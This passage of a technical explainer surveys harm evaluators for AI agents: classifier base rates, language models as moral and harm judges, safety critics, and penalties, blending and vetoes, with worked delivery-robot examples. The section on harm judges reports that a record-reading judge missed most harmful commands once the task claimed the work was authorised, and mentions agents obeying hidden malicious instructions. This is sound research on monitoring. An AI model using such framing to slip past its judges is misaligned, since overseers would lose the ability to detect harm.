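| Stealing | 0.916 | 0.976 | 0.117 | 0.06 |
| Unfairness | 0.670 | 0.667 | 0.026 | 0.01 |

A classifier can have high accuracy and high recall and still be wrong most times it raises a flag, because harmful actions are rare. The disutility classifier's accuracy, recall and precision together imply that only about 1.9% of the actions were harmful and that it wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, the numbers look like this:

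| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 173 | 16 | 189 |
| Harmless | 1,204 | 8,607 | 9,811 |

The 12% error rate applies to a group about 50 times larger than the harmful one, so false flags far outnumber correct ones. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 98.1% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the real one.

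The rarity of harm also affects training. For killing and trespassing, Mujtaba and colleagues had nearly 100 harmful examples and almost 20,000 harmless ones. A model trained on all of them could score well by labelling everything harmless, so they used equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples for each classifier. This forces the model to learn to recognise harm, but it discards most of the harmless examples and leaves very little data for the rarest kinds of conduct, such as unfairness.

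Balancing the training data also changes what the scores mean. A model trained on balanced data estimates the probability of harm as if half of all actions were harmful. If the model is otherwise accurate, developers can correct for this by multiplying its odds by the real odds of harm, which are about 0.019 to 1 when 1.9% of actions are harmful. A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, then becomes odds of 0.17 to 1, a probability of about 15%. A developer who reads the raw score as a 90% chance of harm would greatly overestimate the danger.

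Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false flags because missing a violation is worse in their setting, where a false flag usually only makes the agent more cautious. This is reasonable in a game, and when a flag only makes an action somewhat less likely. It's harder to defend if every flag blocks the action, because the disutility classifier would then block about one in eight harmless actions.

The ModernBERT classifiers seem much better than the RoBERTa models at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Only one point on the disutility classifier's ROC curve is known, but joining it to the ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area under the curve of about 90%. The two teams used different games and labels, and the newer classifiers had more context and more relevant training data, so it isn't clear which of these explains the gap.

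### Large language models as moral judges

Developers can now ask a general-purpose language model for a judgement instead of training a small classifier. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces research on machine moral judgement from ETHICS to Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million human moral judgements. Most of those judgements came from educated crowdworkers in the United States, so even a large set of labels can represent a narrow group.

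Current models agree with people far more often than the first ETHICS models did. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 ETHICS items that require moral judgement rather than factual knowledge or spotting a telltale word. Three people from a pool of five relabelled each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on 88% to 89% of all items and on 91% to 94% of the commonsense items. The human annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time, so the models came about as close to the majority view as could be expected. However, five annotators are a small sample of human opinion, and the models may have been trained on the public ETHICS data.

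Agreement was weaker when annotators and models had to explain their answers. For each action they considered wrong, they chose one or more of ten principles as reasons, such as harm, honesty, justice and respect. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles two annotators both chose by the number at least one of them chose. For commonsense items, the overlap was 0.42 between humans, 0.69 between the three models, and 0.35 between humans and models. For example, a person might cite a breach of trust where a model cites disrespect.

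A model that reaches the right answer for a different reason may give the wrong answer in a new situation where the two reasons lead to different judgements. The researchers raise this possibility but didn't test it. The gap is also modest, because people themselves often disagreed about reasons, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. Because the models overlap so much, a second model is likely to make similar judgements to the first, which makes it less useful as an independent check than a second person would be.

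Two other findings affect how far a developer can trust the scores:

- **Models can be too decisive.** In dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, large models tend to prefer the same options as most people, but according to the survey their preferences are almost absolute where people's are divided. A model might give a harm score close to 1 for an action that only 60% of people would condemn.
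- **Wording matters.** *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports tests of seven models in which positive emotions made actions seem more acceptable and negative emotions made them seem less so. The effect reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements. More capable models were less susceptible.

The second problem is easier to fix than the first. A developer can describe every action in the same neutral format before the model judges it, as long as the task agent doesn't write the description.

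### Language models as harm judges

A judge of an agent's behaviour often has to find the relevant facts, which moral questions such as those in ETHICS state in full. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared judges that had different evidence about agents that operate computers. One judge read the record of what the agent did and said. Another received no record but could inspect the files and other data that the agent left behind. Both used the same language model and definitions of harm.

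The researchers give the example of an agent that sends a slide deck to a company email group, as instructed. The record looks harmless, and only a judge that checks the group's membership would discover that it includes someone outside the company.

| | Harmful episodes | Caught from the record | Caught by inspecting the computer | Caught by at least one judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecodingTrust-Arena (data theft, destructive edits and similar harms) | 66 | 35 (53%) | 60 (91%) | 62 (94%) |
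| OS-Harm (misuse, hidden malicious instructions, misbehaviour) | 61 | 41 (67%) | 39 (64%) | 47 (77%) |

Inspecting the computer helped most in the first benchmark, where the harm usually left traces. In several OS-Harm episodes, the harm was that the agent obeyed a malicious instruction, and the computer looked the same afterwards. Giving one judge both kinds of evidence worked less well than using two judges. On OS-Harm, the judge with both checked the computer only about half as often as the judge without the record, and it missed more harm.

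The record can also mislead a judge. In a small experiment, Setia and colleagues kept the agent's harmful commands the same and changed only how the task was presented. The record-reading judge caught four of six cases, but only one of six when the task included a statement that the work was authorised. The judge that inspected the computer caught all six either way. Six cases are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the record-reading judge's explanations in the main experiments are consistent with it. In 27 of the 31 harmful episodes it missed, it mentioned that the action was authorised, routine or in line with instructions.

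Better coverage came with more false alarms. Among 86 harmless OS-Harm episodes, the record-reading judge flagged 6 (7%) and the other judge flagged 14 (16%). About 41% of all the episodes were harmful, and 41 of the record-reading judge's 47 flags were correct. If only 2% of episodes were harmful, as with the disutility labels in MACHIAVELLI, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 16%, so most flags would be false alarms even with a large language model as the judge.

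A judge can achieve respectable recall without detecting any faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs of a simulated customer support desk and inserted faults into them. Four types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that received only the customer's request and the final reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It received the same input for the clean runs, so it must have flagged them just as often. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all the faults of those four types and none of 100 clean runs. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on clean runs from the flag rate on the faulty versions of the same runs, so that a judge that is only guessing scores zero.

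These judges work after the agent has finished. The one that inspects the computer made about 24 checks per episode on OS-Harm and took between 90 and 150 seconds on average, which is too slow to score every candidate action. Setia and colleagues suggest running it occasionally to find harms that faster automatic checks miss, then writing new checks for those harms. Its verdicts could also serve as labels for training a faster evaluator.

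### A safety critic for harm that arrives later

Suppose a warehouse robot leaves a heavy box sticking over the edge of a high shelf. Nobody is hurt yet, so an annotator might reasonably label the action harmless. A few seconds later, the robot drives past, the shelf shakes and the box falls on a worker.

A safety critic learns which actions lead to later harm. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train one using only a signal I(s), which is 1 if the current state is harmful and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, the signal marks failures such as a robot falling over. For harm to others, it could come from a collision sensor or an injury report.

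The critic's estimate C(s, a) is the chance of harm, now or later, if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. There are two cases. If the current state is already harmful, the chance is 1. If it isn't, any harm must come later, so the chance is the same as the chance of harm from the next state s′, where the agent will take some action a′. Putting the two cases together gives

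C(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · (the average of C(s′, a′) over possible next states and actions)

The episode ends when harm occurs, so the formula counts harm at most once. As with rewards, the discount γ makes later harm count for less. With γ = 1, the formula gives the probability of harm.

In the warehouse, suppose the box has a 30% chance of hitting somebody when the robot drives past, and γ is 0.9. Working backwards:

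1. The box has hit somebody. I(s) = 1, so the estimate is 1.
2. The box is on the edge and the robot drives past. Nobody is hurt yet, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.27.
3. The robot is holding the box and leaves it on the edge. Nobody is hurt yet, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.243.

The action that looked harmless now has a harm score of 0.243. An evaluator trained only on whether somebody gets hurt in the next step would score it 0. The discount makes the score lower than the true probability of 0.3, and the score would be lower still if the harm came later. With γ at 0.99, the score would be 0.294.

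The critic has to estimate the 30% from recorded steps. Much as in Q-learning, it moves its old estimate towards the value on the right-hand side of the formula. The first accident raises the estimate for driving past the box, and later updates raise the estimate for leaving the box on the edge. The critic therefore needs examples of harm, because its estimates won't rise if I(s) is 0 in every record.

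The estimate also depends on what the agent does next. If the robot stops and pushes the box back half the time, the score for leaving it on the edge halves, to about 0.12. Records from an early version of the agent can therefore make a sensible action look dangerous, because that version usually made bad decisions afterwards. To avoid this, Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on the behaviour of an agent that already avoids actions the critic scores as too risky, so the two improve together.

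The researchers collect these examples in a first phase of training, where failures do little damage. They tested the method entirely in simulation but suggest that the examples could also come from a slow-moving robot, a robot supervised by a person, or records of past accidents such as car crashes. The agent then learns a new task with the critic already trained. In one experiment, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to walk at 0.4. While learning the faster pace, it fell in about 5% of attempts, about a third as often as a robot without a critic.

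The new task was similar to the old one, which matters because the method's theoretical guarantee assumes that the critic is exactly right and that the first phase covered every state and action that comes up later. A critic trained on falling boxes in one warehouse might be unable to predict harm from forklifts in another.

### Why conservative critics overestimate harm

If the critic underestimates the harm from an action, the agent may take it and hurt somebody, whereas an overestimate may make the agent take a slower route. Underestimates are also more likely to matter, because the system lets through actions with low scores, including those scored low by mistake.

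Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train the critic to overestimate. Ordinary training reduces the gap between the critic's estimate and the target value from the formula. The conservative version adds a term that raises the scores of actions the agent currently tends to choose and lowers the scores of actions in the records. The two effects cancel out for actions equally common in the agent's current choices and in the records. Scores rise most for actions the agent now favours but has rarely tried, where the critic has the least evidence.

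The size of the increase is easy to calculate if the critic simply keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state. The training then settles at

conservative estimate = ordinary estimate + α × (agent's current probability of the action ÷ the action's share of the records − 1)

The weight α sets how cautious the critic is. Suppose that in some state the agent now chooses an action 40% of the time, the action makes up 10% of the records, and α is 0.05. The critic's estimate for that action rises by 0.05 × (0.40/0.10 − 1) = 0.15. The estimate falls slightly for an action that the agent chooses less often than it appears in the records, so the critic overestimates on average across the agent's current choices, but not for every action.

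In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, this reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and the agents still performed about as well or better. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent can't avoid failure entirely if its only information about danger is a signal that a failure has just occurred, because it has to fail a few times to learn anything. Even with the permitted failure probability set to zero, the agents failed quite a few times early on, while the critic was still inaccurate. Stricter limits also slowed the agents' learning of their tasks.

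### Newer critics from October 2026

A critic that passes information back one step at a time can take a long time to connect an action with harm that happens much later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) instead wait until a simulated run has finished, then label each moment by whether the robot failed within the next H steps, and train the critic to predict these labels. Failures a few steps away count more in training than later ones, because it's less certain that an early action caused a failure much later.

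For a simulated four-legged robot, a horizon H of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. A shorter horizon missed some developing falls. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often became too cautious on unfamiliar ground. Half a second may be enough for a stumble, but the falling box would need a much longer horizon.

As the agent improves, it fails less often, so new data contain fewer examples of failure. A critic trained only on recent data could get worse at recognising failure. Ju and colleagues therefore keep failures in a separate store and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. Like the balanced sampling in MACHIAVELLI, this keeps rare harms in the training data. They also train several critics and give more weight to the most pessimistic ones, which is a second way to make the estimates conservative.

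Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, change what the critic predicts. Their critic estimates how bad the harm will be at its worst, assuming that the agent does everything it can to limit the harm from the next step on. The signal h(s) is positive when the state is harmful, with larger values for worse harm, and zero or negative when it is safe:

C(s, a) = the larger of h(s) and the lowest C(s′, a′) over all actions a′

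For the box on the edge of the shelf, this critic bases its estimate only on the best next action, which is to push the box back, so it would rate leaving the box there as safe. That rating is correct only if the robot does push the box back, so the critic has to keep guiding the robot afterwards. The advantage is that the estimate doesn't depend on how clumsy the agent was when the records were made.

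Predicting severity also helps when every option is harmful. A critic that gives only the probability of harm may rate all the actions close to 1, which makes it hard to pick the least harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a humanoid robot standing near an area that represented a person. When somebody pushed the robot too hard for it to recover, it fell away from the area. In simulated cases where the robot entered the area under every method they compared, it went in the least far on average under theirs. However, they measured harm by how far the robot's body entered the area, not by the force of an impact or the injury it would cause. The tests on a physical robot were demonstrations without statistics.

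Most research on safety critics uses the robot's own failures, such as falling or dropping an object. The mathematics is the same for harm to others, but the data are harder to get. A robot can detect its own fall with a motion sensor, while an injury to somebody else may happen out of its sight or become clear only days later.

### When each kind of evaluator is usable

Labels are the better choice when people can recognise the harm from a description and causing it to collect real examples would be unacceptable. For example, people can label driving along a crowded pavement as dangerous without anyone being hit. Labels are also the only practical option for wrongs such as deception, which may leave no measurable trace. But annotators have to foresee the consequences, and they rarely know exact probabilities. An annotator could say that the delivery agent's route past the school is riskier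 than the ring road, but couldn't be expected to know that the risks are 35% and 5%.

Outcome data can supply such numbers if the system can detect harm and if harm is common enough to learn from. If a type of accident happens once in 10,000 trips, 100,000 trips will contain only about ten examples. A developer can't ethically collect more by letting the agent hurt people, so the rest have to come from a simulator or from records of past accidents. A simulator can produce thousands of collisions, but the critic will learn how simulated pedestrians behave. Historical records describe real people, but perhaps not the situations a new agent encounters. Like all outcome data, they also can't reveal counterfactual harm.

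A developer can also combine the two methods, using labels to identify harmful states and a safety critic to trace the harm back to earlier actions. The labels then have to be very precise. If a classifier wrongly flags 12% of harmless states and its mistakes are independent, a sequence of ten harmless states has a 72% chance of at least one false flag. A critic trained on those flags would learn to treat almost every long task as dangerous. Judging each episode once, at the end, avoids this build-up. Setia and colleagues' two judges would have false alarm rates of 7% and 16% per episode, regardless of the number of steps.

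## Connecting the evaluator to the agent: penalties, blending and vetoes

A harm score affects an agent's behaviour only when a rule connects it to the agent's choices, and different rules can produce very different behaviour from the same scores. With the Q-values and harm scores from the delivery example, the agent goes past the school under one rule, takes the ring road under another, and under a third still drives along the crowded pavement about one time in three.

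The main rules for connecting an evaluator to an agent are older than harm evaluators. According to the survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), Knox and Stone proposed eight ways to combine task reward with a learned model of a person's feedback, and a harm evaluator can take the place of that model.

In the formulas below, h(s, a) is the harm score of action a in state s, τ is the threshold and λ is the penalty weight. The examples assume each delivery is a single decision, so an action's Q-value is the average reward it earns.

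### Reward penalties

With a reward penalty, the agent acts first and the system then reduces the reward it learns from:

r′ = r − λ if h(s, a) > τ, and r′ = r otherwise

Suppose λ is 10 and τ is 0.39. The pavement route's harm score of 0.70 is above τ, so its average reward drops from 9 to −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first penalised trip lowers its Q-value from 9 to 8, equal to that of the street past the school, and the second lowers it to 7.1. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value then switches to the school route. By then it has driven along the pavement twice, with a 91% chance of injuring somebody.

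The system can instead deduct points for injuries that actually happen. At 10 points per injury, the average deduction for the pavement is 7 points, and the four Q-values settle at 2, 4.5, 5.5 and 1.9. The agent now prefers the ring road, but it learns this only by injuring people.

The update rule also carries a reward penalty back to earlier decisions, so an agent that loses points for driving on the pavement gradually learns not to turn towards it. The penalty has to be large enough to make another route score higher. A deduction of 0.5 would leave the pavement route at 8.5, still the best of the four. The penalty also has to last, because the agent could go back to the harmful route if it faded. One of Knox and Stone's methods gradually reduces the weight on the feedback, which suits advice meant to speed up learning but not a harm penalty.

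Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, multiply the reward by the estimated probability that the whole episode stays safe. In the delivery example, the rewards become 9 × 0.30 = 2.7 for the pavement, 5.2 for the school route, 5.7 for the ring road and just under 2 for waiting, so the agent takes the ring road. To make the agent more cautious, they raise the probability to a power k, and the delivery agent would choose to wait once k reached 27. Rewards must never be negative in this method, because multiplying a loss by a small probability would make a dangerous action look better.

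### Value penalties

A value penalty lowers an action's Q-value before the agent chooses, so it can prevent the first harmful trip. The version with a threshold is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if h(s, a) > τ, and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise

and the proportional version is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ · h(s, a)

Both are forms of action biasing, a method listed in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + B · H(s, a), where H is a person's rating of the action and B is the weight on that rating.

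| Action | Q-value | Harm score | After a 10-point penalty above 0.39 | After a penalty of 10 × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pavement | 9 | 0.70 | −1 | 2 |
| B: past the school | 8 | 0.35 | **8** | 4.5 |
| C: ring road | 6 | 0.05 | 6 | **5.5** |
| D: wait | 2 | 0.01 | 2 | 1.9 |

The threshold version selects the school route. That route's score of 0.35 is just below the cut-off, so the agent ignores a one-in-three chance of injuring somebody. The proportional version takes 3.5 points off that route and selects the ring road.

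If the agent chooses by softmax with a scaling factor of 1, subtracting 10 from one Q-value divides that action's odds by about 22,000. In practice this is close to a ban, unless every available action is over the threshold. Subtracting 10 from all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the agent favours whichever harmful action earns the most. A proportional penalty would still shift the odds towards the less harmful actions.

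A value penalty can also fail to change the choices that lead up to a harmful action. If the update rule keeps using the original Q-values, the agent still counts the reward from a harmful action several steps ahead. It may then move to a state where the only valuable action is one it will almost never take.

### Blending

Blending leaves the Q-values alone and mixes two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − w) · P_agent(a) + w · P_evaluator(a)

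The weight w runs from 0, where the agent decides everything, to 1, where the evaluator does. In the version by Mujtaba and colleagues, P_agent is the softmax of the Q-values. P_evaluator is the softmax of the classifier's negated raw scores, so less harmful actions get higher probabilities.

The raw score of such a classifier is normally the logarithm of the odds of harm, ln(h ÷ (1 − h)). Reversing the sign and taking the exponential gives (1 − h) ÷ h, the odds that the action is harmless. For the delivery agent with w = 0.5, the sums are as follows:

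| Action | exp(Q) | Agent's probability | (1 − h) ÷ h | Evaluator's probability | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pavement | 8,103.1 | 70.5% | 0.43 | 0.4% | 35.4% |
| B: past the school | 2,981.0 | 25.9% | 1.86 | 1.5% | 13.7% |
| C: ring road | 403.4 | 3.5% | 19.00 | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| D: wait | 7.4 | 0.1% | 99.00 | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| Sum | 11,494.9 | 100% | 120.29 | 100% | 100% |

The evaluator gives the pavement almost no probability, yet the agent still drives along it on 35% of deliveries. Blending works like a coin toss before each decision to settle whether the agent or the evaluator chooses, so the evaluator has no influence when the agent chooses. Pavement driving would fall below 1% of deliveries only if w exceeded 0.99, and the agent would then wait on more than four deliveries in five.

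The ring road, the sensible compromise, gets a probability of less than 10% because neither the agent nor the evaluator ranks it first. Averaging the two sets of probabilities doesn't help an action that both rate as acceptable. A value penalty does, because it adds the scores before the softmax.

When there are several classifiers, Mujtaba and colleagues average the probabilities from all of them, so an action that only one classifier flags as harmful can keep a substantial share of the probability.

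### Vetoes and fallback actions

A veto removes every action whose harm score is above the threshold and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

π′(a|s) = π(a|s) ÷ the sum of π(b|s) over all permitted actions b, if h(s, a) ≤ τ

π′(a|s) = 0, if h(s, a) > τ

Srinivasan and colleagues apply this rule with their safety critic. For the delivery agent, vetoing actions scored above 0.10 leaves two options, taking the ring road or waiting. The agent takes the ring road 98% of the time.

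*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls this masking and compares it with two methods applied after the agent proposes an action. Replacement substitutes a different action for a vetoed one. Projection substitutes the closest permitted action, which works well for continuous quantities such as speed. If the agent proposes 30 km/h and the limit is 20, it drives at 20. Projection is hard to apply to a list of actions like the delivery agent's, since there is no obvious distance between taking the ring road and waiting.

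When the system replaces a vetoed action, the substitute, or fallback action, can matter more than the agent's own preferences. The delivery agent proposes the pavement or the school route 96% of the time. If the system replaces those proposals with a random permitted action, the agent waits on 48% of deliveries, compared with 96% if the fallback is always to wait.

The agent can adapt if it keeps learning, but this depends on what the system records after a veto. Suppose the agent proposes the pavement, the system makes it wait, and the reward is 2. There are four possible records:

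- **The proposed action with the reward received.** The pavement's Q-value falls towards 2, and the agent switches to another route.
- **The proposed action with an extra penalty.** The Q-value falls further and faster.
- **The action actually taken.** This is accurate, but it updates only the Q-value for waiting. The pavement stays at 9, so the agent goes on proposing it and goes on waiting.
- **Both the action taken and the penalised proposal.** The agent learns about waiting and also learns to stop proposing the pavement.

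Krasowski and colleagues tested the three kinds of veto on a pendulum and a simulated drone with five learning algorithms. No method let the agent reach an unsafe state, and replacement gave the best average performance. Adding a penalty each time a veto changed the agent's action improved training further. The safety checks came from mathematical models of the two machines, so the experiment doesn't show how well any of the vetoes works with a learned harm score.

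Masking also requires changing the update rule to use the best permitted next action instead of the best of all actions. Otherwise, the agent will count rewards it can never collect.

If no action passes, the agent in Srinivasan and colleagues' method takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In their experiments, this was typically a movement that steadied the robot but left it little chance of earning more reward in that episode. A developer can also supply a failsafe controller, such as one that brings a vehicle to a stop. Somebody needs to check that either fallback is harmless. For example, a delivery robot that waits can harm someone who needs the insulin in its parcel.

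It's better to keep the agent from ever running out of permitted actions. Suppose a van turns into a narrow street at high speed. Nobody is there yet, so a check of the immediate result finds no harm. If a child then steps out, it may be too late to brake or swerve. Krasowski and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if every state it could lead to is safe and offers at least one further safe action. An agent that starts in a safe state then always has a safe action available.

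### How the methods compare on the delivery example

The next table shows what the agent does under each method if it chooses by softmax with a scaling factor of 1. The last column uses the original Q-values, so it measures how good the choices are for the delivery.

| Method | A | B | C | D | Chance of injury | Average Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluator | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 58.6% | 8.6 |
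| 10-point value penalty above 0.39 | 0.0% | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 31.4% | 7.7 |
| Value penalty of 10 × score | 2.1% | 25.8% | 70.2% | 1.9% | 14.0% | 6.5 |
| Blending, w = 0.5 | 35.4% | 13.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 30.5% | 5.7 |
| Veto above 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 98.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 5.9 |

Different thresholds and weights would change these numbers, so the table doesn't rank the methods in general, but it shows that blending can be an inefficient way to reduce harm. Blending leaves about the same risk of injury as the penalty with a threshold but yields two points less value. The veto yields slightly more value than blending, with less than a sixth of the risk.

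The example also assumes that the harm scores are right, which favours the proportional penalty. With an unreliable evaluator, the order can change.

### Penalties in the Jiminy Cricket games

Hendrycks and colleagues compared several penalties in their 25 text adventures. The task agent was CALM, a version of DRRN in which the language model GPT-2 proposes the candidate actions. They trained it separately from each game's five starting points, for 125 runs per method. Each run lasted up to 15,000 steps, with at most 100 actions per playthrough, and they averaged the results over the last 50 playthroughs.

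The value penalties had a weight of 10. The researchers set the commonsense morality model's threshold at 0.39 to limit false alarms to 10%. The reward penalty was 0.5 for each flagged action.

| Method | Evaluator | Immorality | Percent Completion | Relative Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| Value penalty with threshold | Commonsense morality | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
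| Proportional value penalty | Commonsense morality | 2.42 | 3.08 | 0.79 |
| Value penalty with threshold | Wellbeing | 2.44 | 3.96 | 0.62 |
| Reward penalty | Commonsense morality | 2.15 | 3.68 | 0.58 |
| Reward penalty | Oracle | 1.26 | 3.64 | 0.35 |
| Value penalty with threshold | Oracle | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |

The value penalty with a threshold was the best method that didn't use the true labels. It reduced Immorality by 39% and barely affected progress. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its results. The unguided agent's Immorality was about 65% higher than the guided agent's, which may explain the error.) Immorality was also lower throughout training, so the agent didn't have to commit harmful acts to learn to avoid them.

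The reduction varies widely between games. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, but two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total reduction. In *Starcross* it dropped from 10.76 to 1.47, although neither agent made any progress in that game. Without these two games, the average reduction is about 26%.

The proportional penalty did worse on both measures, unlike in the delivery example. The likely reason, which Hendrycks and colleagues also give, is that the scores were noisy. Suppose a harmless action gets a score of 0.2 and a harmful one gets 0.5. The proportional penalty takes 2 points off the harmless action, which cuts its odds to about a seventh, and only 5 off the harmful one. The version with a threshold takes nothing off the harmless action and the full 10 points off the harmful one. A proportional penalty therefore makes more sense when a score of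 0.2 means a 20% chance of harm.

The wellbeing model allowed more immoral conduct overall than the commonsense model, but less of the most severe kind. Acts of degree 3, such as killing, contributed 0.040 to Immorality with the wellbeing model and 0.054 with the commonsense model. Both numbers are small, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer who cares mainly about severe harm might choose a different evaluator from one who also wants to reduce lying and trespassing.

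### What the oracle comparison shows

An oracle evaluator, which uses the true labels, helps distinguish errors in the harm scores from flaws in how the scores are connected to the agent. With the oracle, the value penalty reduced Immorality by 3.00, from 3.13 to 0.13. With the learned evaluator, the same penalty reduced it by 1.23, or 41% as much. Most of the immoral conduct that remained with the learned evaluator therefore came from its scoring mistakes.

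Changing how the evaluator connects to the agent made much less difference when the evaluator was poor. Switching from a reward penalty to a value penalty lowered Immorality by only 0.25 with the commonsense model, compared with 1.13 with the oracle. A developer with a weak evaluator would probably gain more from improving it than from redesigning the connection.

Using the oracle reduced progress only from 3.68% to 3.52%, so nearly all of the harm to others was unnecessary for the points these agents earned. This may not hold for stronger players, since a full score requires some immoral actions.

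### Larger reward penalties

Value penalties did better than reward penalties in the Jiminy Cricket results, but the comparison is uneven. A value penalty of 10 almost bans an action, while a reward deduction of 0.5 can easily be smaller than the points the action earns.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tests a much larger reward penalty in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and explores. In one task, the agent loses 10 points whenever it kills a harmless creature such as a cow. Killing provides easy food, worth about 2.5 points at the margin, but the agent can also grow plants. A hand-written program detects the killings, so the evaluator is close to an oracle.

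| Agent | Episodes with at least one killing | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95% | 37.1 |
| 10-point reward penalty | 1% | 31.8 |

A reward penalty can therefore remove almost all of a particular harm if the deduction clearly exceeds the gain and the detector rarely makes mistakes. The agent gave up about 14% of its return. It also needed a lot of practice, at a billion steps per run, and could learn from the penalty only by killing creatures, which is acceptable in a simulator.

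A fixed deduction still lets an agent do serious harm in a few episodes as long as its average is good. Singh and colleagues therefore also tested a reward with a budget for each episode:

utility = gate × return − charge × number of violations

The gate is close to 1 while the agent is within its budget and close to 0 afterwards, so going over the budget cancels almost all credit for the task. The agent's input includes its running totals, so it can track how close it is to the limit. With a budget of one killing, the agent killed more than one creature in 0.4% of episodes, compared with 13.8% for an agent with a small fixed deduction and a slightly higher average return. The agent with the budget still killed a creature in about half of its episodes because the budget allowed one.

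### Blending in MACHIAVELLI

Mujtaba and colleagues tested blending on agents that had learned from reward alone, for 50,000 steps in each of the ten MACHIAVELLI games. They mixed in the classifiers' probabilities without training the agents further. For comparison, they trained other agents with value penalties based on an earlier evaluator that predicts immorality, lost wellbeing and power-seeking.

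In the next table, random play scores 100 for violations, and lower is better.

| Agent | Points | Total violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward alone | 29.67 | 162 |
| Trained with value penalties | 27.65 | 106 |
| Blending, w = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Blending, w = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Blending, w = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 |
| Evaluator alone, w = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 |

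The researchers conclude that agents behave more ethically with blending than when trained with value penalties. The difference in total violations is small, with blending at 0.5 removing 62 points' worth and the value penalties removing 56. But blending also loses 47% of the game points, compared with 7% for the value penalties.

The clearest comparison is at w = 0.2, where both methods have a violation score of 106 but blending loses 35% of the points, five times as much as value penalties do. Adding blending to agents trained with value penalties didn't help much. At w = 0.2, their violations fell from about 106 to 104, while their points fell from 27.65 to 18.3. These results favour value penalties for a developer who can retrain the agent and cares about overall violations.

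Blending makes the agent worse at the game because the evaluator knows nothing about the game's goal. When the evaluator has control, it chooses almost at random among the actions it considers harmless, and on its own it earns no more points than random play. Suppose a prize requires five correct choices in a row, and the agent always chooses correctly while the evaluator does so one time in three. At w = 0.5, each choice is correct with probability 2/3, so the chance of winning the prize is only 13%.

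Blending does better than value penalties at reducing one particular kind of conduct. Each blended agent in the experiment targeted a single type of violation, and the totals in the table are averages over these agents. On the type it targeted, the blended agent at w = 0.5 scored lower than the agent trained with value penalties in all ten cases. For planning or wishing harm to others, the scores were 75 and 114. Averaged over the ten types, they were 89 and 109.

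This advantage requires a separate setting for each type of violation, and reducing one type can increase another. Some games offer deception as an alternative to killing, so an agent that avoids killing may lie more. The two methods also used different evaluators, so better classifiers may explain some of the improvement. Results varied widely across the ten games, so the difference in total violations (100 versus 106) is too small to show which method is more ethical.

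The main practical advantage of blending is that a developer can change w at any time without retraining the agent. But the same method can also push a trained agent towards more violations.

### What a perfect veto would cost

A veto blocks actions and interrupts learning, which could make an agent worse at its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, the agent can still learn to perform as well as any agent that never causes a failure.

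The definition of a perfect filter starts with a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. The safe set is the largest group of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever, with certainty. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in the safe set. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one.

If such a filter exists and the agent starts in the safe set, the theorem guarantees three results:

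- The agent never causes a failure, even at the beginning of training.
- A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges with the filter in place, provided that its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold.
- If the agent learns a policy that is within ε of the best possible with the filter, then that policy, run with the same filter, is within ε of the best policy that never fails.

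The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter lets through when the agent proposes a. The best value the agent can get from state s satisfies

V(s) = the maximum over all actions a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · the average of V(s′)]

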